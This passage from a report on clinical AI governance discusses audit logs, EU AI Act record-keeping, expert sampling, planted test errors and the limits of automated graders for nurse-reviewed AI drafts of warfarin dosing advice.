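Only the San Diego project used a language model, and none of the four projects had a clinician sign off on treatment advice that a model had drafted. MedLog is therefore better tested for monitoring models than for holding reviewers to account. It has no separate field for a reviewer's qualification, edits or reading time. A clinic could store the edits as feedback and take some of the timing from the health record's log, but it would have to add its own field for the nurse's qualification.

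A rural clinic could start with a smaller audit trail. Noori and colleagues suggest that places with few resources record only the header, the model and the output, and store records on the device until it can connect. Those records would include what the model advised about the warfarin but not who approved it, so this clinic should add the reviewer before any other field.

### What the EU will require

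Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). According to the full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 12*), the logs' purposes include identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. The article requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, and has no equivalent requirement for the person who approved a warfarin dose.

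Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Developers have a similar duty, as datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* explains. Six months is short for medicine, since patients in many countries have years to bring a claim. A clinic that deleted the man's record after seven months might meet the minimum but be unable to explain his dose to a court, so it should keep records for longer.

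The amendments that postponed the Act's duties for medical devices to August 2028 also cover logging. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that they took effect on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) adds that they limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection, and that the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. Developers have little detail to work from in the meantime. An updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

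Much of the evidence about oversight is created before the nurse opens a draft. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart when they should be able to name the reviewer and show her authority to decide, what should make her intervene, and the escalation route. The clinic should keep the protocol and duty rota that applied that day, the name of the manager who assigned the reviews, and any complaints about the doctor's phone. Otherwise the trail would record the nurse's every click but none of her manager's decisions, and an investigator would find mostly the nurse's mistakes.

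### What a log cannot show

An approval without edits could mean that the nurse checked the draft and agreed with it, or that she clicked without reading. We can't tell which from the 41 seconds, because she may have spent them reading the draft or answering the patient's question while it sat open. A haematologist might recognise a correct dose in eight seconds, and the nurse could study a wrong one for five minutes without learning anything. Reading time is useful mainly when it is extremely short, since someone who approved 40 drafts in two minutes can't have read them. Edits are also weak evidence, as Biro's experiment showed.

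A log can't easily show what caused a decision either. In Bern, patients had a particular blood test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration on their own. Likewise, the nurse approved 5 mg after reading the draft, but she might have kept him on 5 mg anyway. The clinic could tell only if she had recorded her own plan before reading the draft.

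Some events never reach the log. Noori and colleagues note that MedLog would not record staff's use of consumer chatbots on their own devices. It also would not record a call to the doctor from the nurse's mobile phone. "None recorded" in the escalation field is therefore a reason to ask the nurse whether she tried to reach the doctor, and to check the phone records if she says yes.

### Reasons written for the file

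Written reasons may not supply the information that clicks leave out. A nurse who has to justify 50 approvals a day will soon find a phrase that the software accepts, such as "Reviewed and agree". This protects her slightly, but an investigator learns almost nothing from it. She could also ask the model to write her reasons, so even fluent and specific ones might not be her own.

A clinic would learn more by asking the reviewer for a fact than for a justification. If the software stored the reviewer's answer to a screening question about medicines started or stopped in the past two weeks, someone could later compare it with the pharmacy's records. Free-text reasons are probably worth requiring only for risky drugs and for rejections of the model's advice, because there would be fewer of them and somebody may read them.

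Reasons for rejection can also help to correct the model. Chen and colleagues compared different kinds of feedback in 150 cases where an AI system had made its first serious error. The system's next decision fixed the error in 24.8% of cases when it was only told to reconsider, and in 73.6% when the feedback explained the problem, the right action and the clinical grounds. A non-expert can seldom write such a full explanation, but a note such as "he started an antibiotic yesterday" can supply part of it.

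Although detailed corrections were the better feedback, a new, unrelated safety problem appeared within the next two decisions after 30.2% of them, compared with 19.7% of bare rejections. Reviewers should therefore read the new draft as carefully as the first, even when the original error is gone, and the log should keep both drafts.

### Privacy, surveillance and lawsuits

A complete trail is another place from which a patient's medical details can leak. Noori and colleagues suggest restricting access and storing pointers to the chart instead of copies. Pointers reduce the sensitive data in the log, but they have to lead to the chart as it stood at 10:12. If the antibiotic was missing from the list that morning and somebody added it the next day, a pointer to the current list would make it look as if the model had been given this information.

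The same design affects what patients can see. Noori and colleagues say that using pointers could keep MedLog outside the "designated record set", broadly the part of the record that American patients have a legal right to inspect. They also suggest that patients could download a history of the AI's part in their care. Allowing the download is much better for accountability, because patients who can't see the log have to rely on the clinic to check it for them.

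An audit trail that times the nurse to the second also puts her under surveillance. Under Article 26, employers must tell workers before they use a high-risk AI system at the workplace, but that notice doesn't settle who may use her reading times against her. She can leave drafts open while she does something else if her manager rewards longer reading, and she may stop calling the doctor if he treats escalation as weakness. Noori and colleagues raise this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which people improve the measure instead of what it was meant to measure. They recommend that clinicians help govern the logs and that organisations decide in advance how to analyse them. A clinic could reasonably use individual times for coaching, and for discipline only when something else suggests serious carelessness.

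In a lawsuit, the trail could help or hurt almost anyone involved. The 41 seconds look bad for the nurse, but the entry about her training looks worse for the clinic. Logging less to limit this risk could easily backfire, because missing records leave the clinic unable to prove its own account. Under the new EU product rules, a missing log that the law requires can also count against a developer. American law often protects a hospital's internal quality reviews from use in lawsuits, but generally not the original records, so the clinic's staff may be able to discuss the error fairly freely while the log stays available to the patient.

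### How many drafts should an expert check?

The trail becomes more useful when someone who can judge the dose reads part of it. Suppose that 2.8% of released drafts are wrong, as in the earlier example of a reviewer who catches 30% of errors. The clinic doesn't know this figure, so it asks a pharmacist to check a random sample of *n* drafts. Each draft has a 97.2% chance of being right, so the chance that the whole sample contains no errors is 0.972 multiplied by itself *n* times:

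**chance of finding no errors = 0.972ⁿ**

The smallest sample with a 95% chance of containing at least one error is 106 drafts. It contains about three errors on average.

That is enough to show that errors are getting through, but comparing two reviewers takes far more work. Suppose a second nurse releases only 1.4% wrong drafts, half as many. The number of drafts the pharmacist must check for each nurse is approximately:

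***n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.028 and 0.014, the pharmacist must check about 1,640 drafts for each nurse. If each nurse approves 20 drafts a day and the pharmacist checks one in ten, that takes 820 working days, or more than three years. The clinic would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

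These figures assume that both nurses receive similar drafts, that errors occur independently, and that the pharmacist is always right. Errors may instead come in clusters, for example when a new version of the model repeats one mistake about one drug. Experts also miss errors. If the pharmacist overlooked a third of the wrong drafts, she would need to review 159 drafts instead of 106 to have the same chance of noticing at least one wrong draft.

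#### Checking risky drafts more often

The pharmacist can find more of the dangerous errors by choosing which drafts to check. In the earlier example of 10,000 drafts, 1,000 concerned blood thinners and a few other dangerous drugs, and these included half of the 280 wrong drafts. If she checks 100 of these 1,000, she might find 14 wrong, compared with two in 100 of the other 9,000.

She found 16 errors in 200 drafts, but that 8% overstates the clinic's error rate because she deliberately looked where errors were common. Each dangerous-drug draft she checked represents ten, and each of the others 90. Her estimate is (14 × 10) + (2 × 90) = 320 wrong drafts, or 3.2% of the total, which is close to the true 2.8%. Chen and colleagues used the same method, sampling more heavily from cases that an automated judge had flagged and then weighting the results.

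The estimate is rough, since one more error among the ordinary drafts would have raised it by 90. But the pharmacist found 14 errors about dangerous drugs, whereas a random sample of 200 would have contained about three.

### Planting errors on purpose

Most real drafts are correct, so they don't show how well a reviewer catches errors. A clinic can measure this by adding drafts it knows to be wrong. If the model is wrong 4% of the time, the nurse who releases errors in 2.8% of drafts catches 30% of the model's errors, and the nurse who releases them in 1.4% catches 65%. To tell those two catch rates apart, the formula requires 28 planted errors for each nurse, and a common variant requires 31. About 30 planted errors per nurse can therefore replace 1,640 expert-checked drafts. If one draft in 50 were a test, a nurse who reviewed 20 drafts a day would see 30 tests in 75 working days.

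*VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a control whose effectiveness needs direct testing. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for scientific work in which the organisers establish the right answer independently, keep a verified reference, introduce one known error, and record the conditions and the time. It cautions that the procedure would need validation with clinical cases and clinical judges before being used in patient care.

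Other fields already test people in this way. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. In American laboratories, people who examine cervical smears must pass a regular test on slides with known diagnoses. The airport method is closer to what a clinic needs because screeners don't know which bags are tests, whereas the smear test measures what people can do when they know they are being checked.

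Planted drafts should concern fictional patients, and the software must block their release and tell the nurse that a draft was a test as soon as she has decided on it. The clinic should tell staff that tests occur without saying when. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, since a tenfold overdose is much easier to spot than a missing antibiotic. Some test drafts should give unusual but correct advice, to show whether she makes good drafts worse, although 30 of those would be far too few to measure how often she does so if the rate is 1%.

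The test is most useful if the nurse learns from it, as Penda's officers seem to have learned from coaching and their own results. If she misses the warfarin interaction in a planted draft and a pharmacist then explains it, she will be better prepared for the next real patient.

### Automated graders

A clinic with thousands of drafts might want software to check them. The usual approach has a language model score each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding one medical error to an otherwise unchanged answer and scoring both versions. On three medical benchmarks, the two versions most often got the same score. On HealthBench, which had the best result, the original won only about 60% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Chance would give 50%.

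Errors in doses and numerical thresholds were among the least often detected, even though the clinicians who reviewed examples agreed that they could change a patient's care. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no visible difference to the score. Rubric writers work in advance and can't list every possible wrong number, which is a serious weakness for a clinic worried about warfarin.

Farrow and colleagues also tried searching for evidence on each claim in an answer. This caught about 78% of the tested errors that had not changed the score, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of those flags may have been correct.

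Graders can also flag harm too often. The automated judge in Chen's study rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the physicians. The physicians' figure is also debatable, because when ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, their agreement on whether the harm was at least moderate was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A clinic that reports an error rate should therefore state who decided what counted as an error. It is probably easier to agree that a dose doesn't account for a listed interaction than on how much harm would follow.

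When a model judge measures a clinic's error rate, a fall in that rate might only reflect a change in the judge. None of the 49 studies of model judges that Li and colleagues reviewed tested whether a judge's scores stay stable over time.

These graders are still useful for choosing which drafts the pharmacist reads first. She should also read a random sample of the drafts they pass, because otherwise nobody would discover the errors they miss.

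### Monitoring a skill across several tasks

Even a good audit of warfarin drafts could miss a problem that shows up only slightly in each of the model's tasks. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose monitoring by capability, a general skill such as summarising, translating or answering clinical questions. Staff would pool results from every task that relies on the same model and skill.

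They give an invented example of a hospital that uses one model to write discharge summaries, visit notes and patients' instructions. In each task, the model occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely to cause concern. When the hospital pools the cases, it finds that the omissions happen when the input exceeds a certain length, so it shortens the input for all three tasks. In the rural clinic, pooling cases might show that the model often ignores medicines added in the past day, both when drafting advice on a dose and when summarising a visit.

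Kellogg and colleagues suggest that automated checks screen everything and people review the flagged cases. They also propose tracking how often staff edit, accept or escalate drafts. Those rates are hard to interpret when the reviewers aren't experts, because a fall in edits could mean that the model has improved or that the nurses reviewing its drafts have stopped reading them.

The proposal is plausible, but Kellogg and colleagues offer no results from a working hospital. Pooling can also hide a rare danger. If the model handles most drug questions well but fails on warfarin with this antibiotic, its average will still look good. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists this masking of clinically important errors as one way monitoring fails. Kellogg and colleagues accept that the riskiest uses still need their own monitoring, and a clinic should count warfarin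 dosing among them.

Somebody must also have the power to act on the monitoring results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes giving oversight staff the authority to restrict or suspend the system. If a pharmacist can only write a monthly report, the same error may recur until the manager reads it.

### Does a later audit help the patient?

If the pharmacist checks a random 106 of 10,000 drafts, the chance that she reads this man's is about 1%. Even if she does, a monthly audit could reach his case three weeks after the bleed. An expert audit mainly holds the clinic accountable for how it runs its reviews. It can show that the nurse shouldn't be approving warfarin doses, and the clinic can change that for the next patient.

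An audit trail can do more for individual patients if an expert reviews it quickly. A pharmacist who read every warfarin draft on the afternoon the nurse approved it could phone a patient before his evening tablet, or the next morning at the latest. An expert would then be checking the dose soon after the nurse did, and the clinic might reasonably ask why the draft went to the nurse first.

An audit can also help identify patients outside its sample who may have been affected by the same error. Once the pharmacist has found one missed interaction, she can search the trail for every patient on warfarin who started an antibiotic and received advice from the same version of the model. She can do this only if the trail records patients' medicines and the model's version. Similarly, under American rules on cervical smears, a laboratory that finds a serious abnormality must re-examine that patient's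 negative slides from the previous five years, if it still has them, and notify her doctor of any discrepancy that affects her current care.

If the search comes too late to prevent the man's injury, the clinic can still use the trail to explain to him what happened. Someone has to tell him that the record exists, go through it with him, and answer his questions about why a nurse without training in warfarin dosing was approving his dose. If the clinic reports the error to its quality committee and changes its protocol without contacting him, it has not yet accounted to him for his injury.
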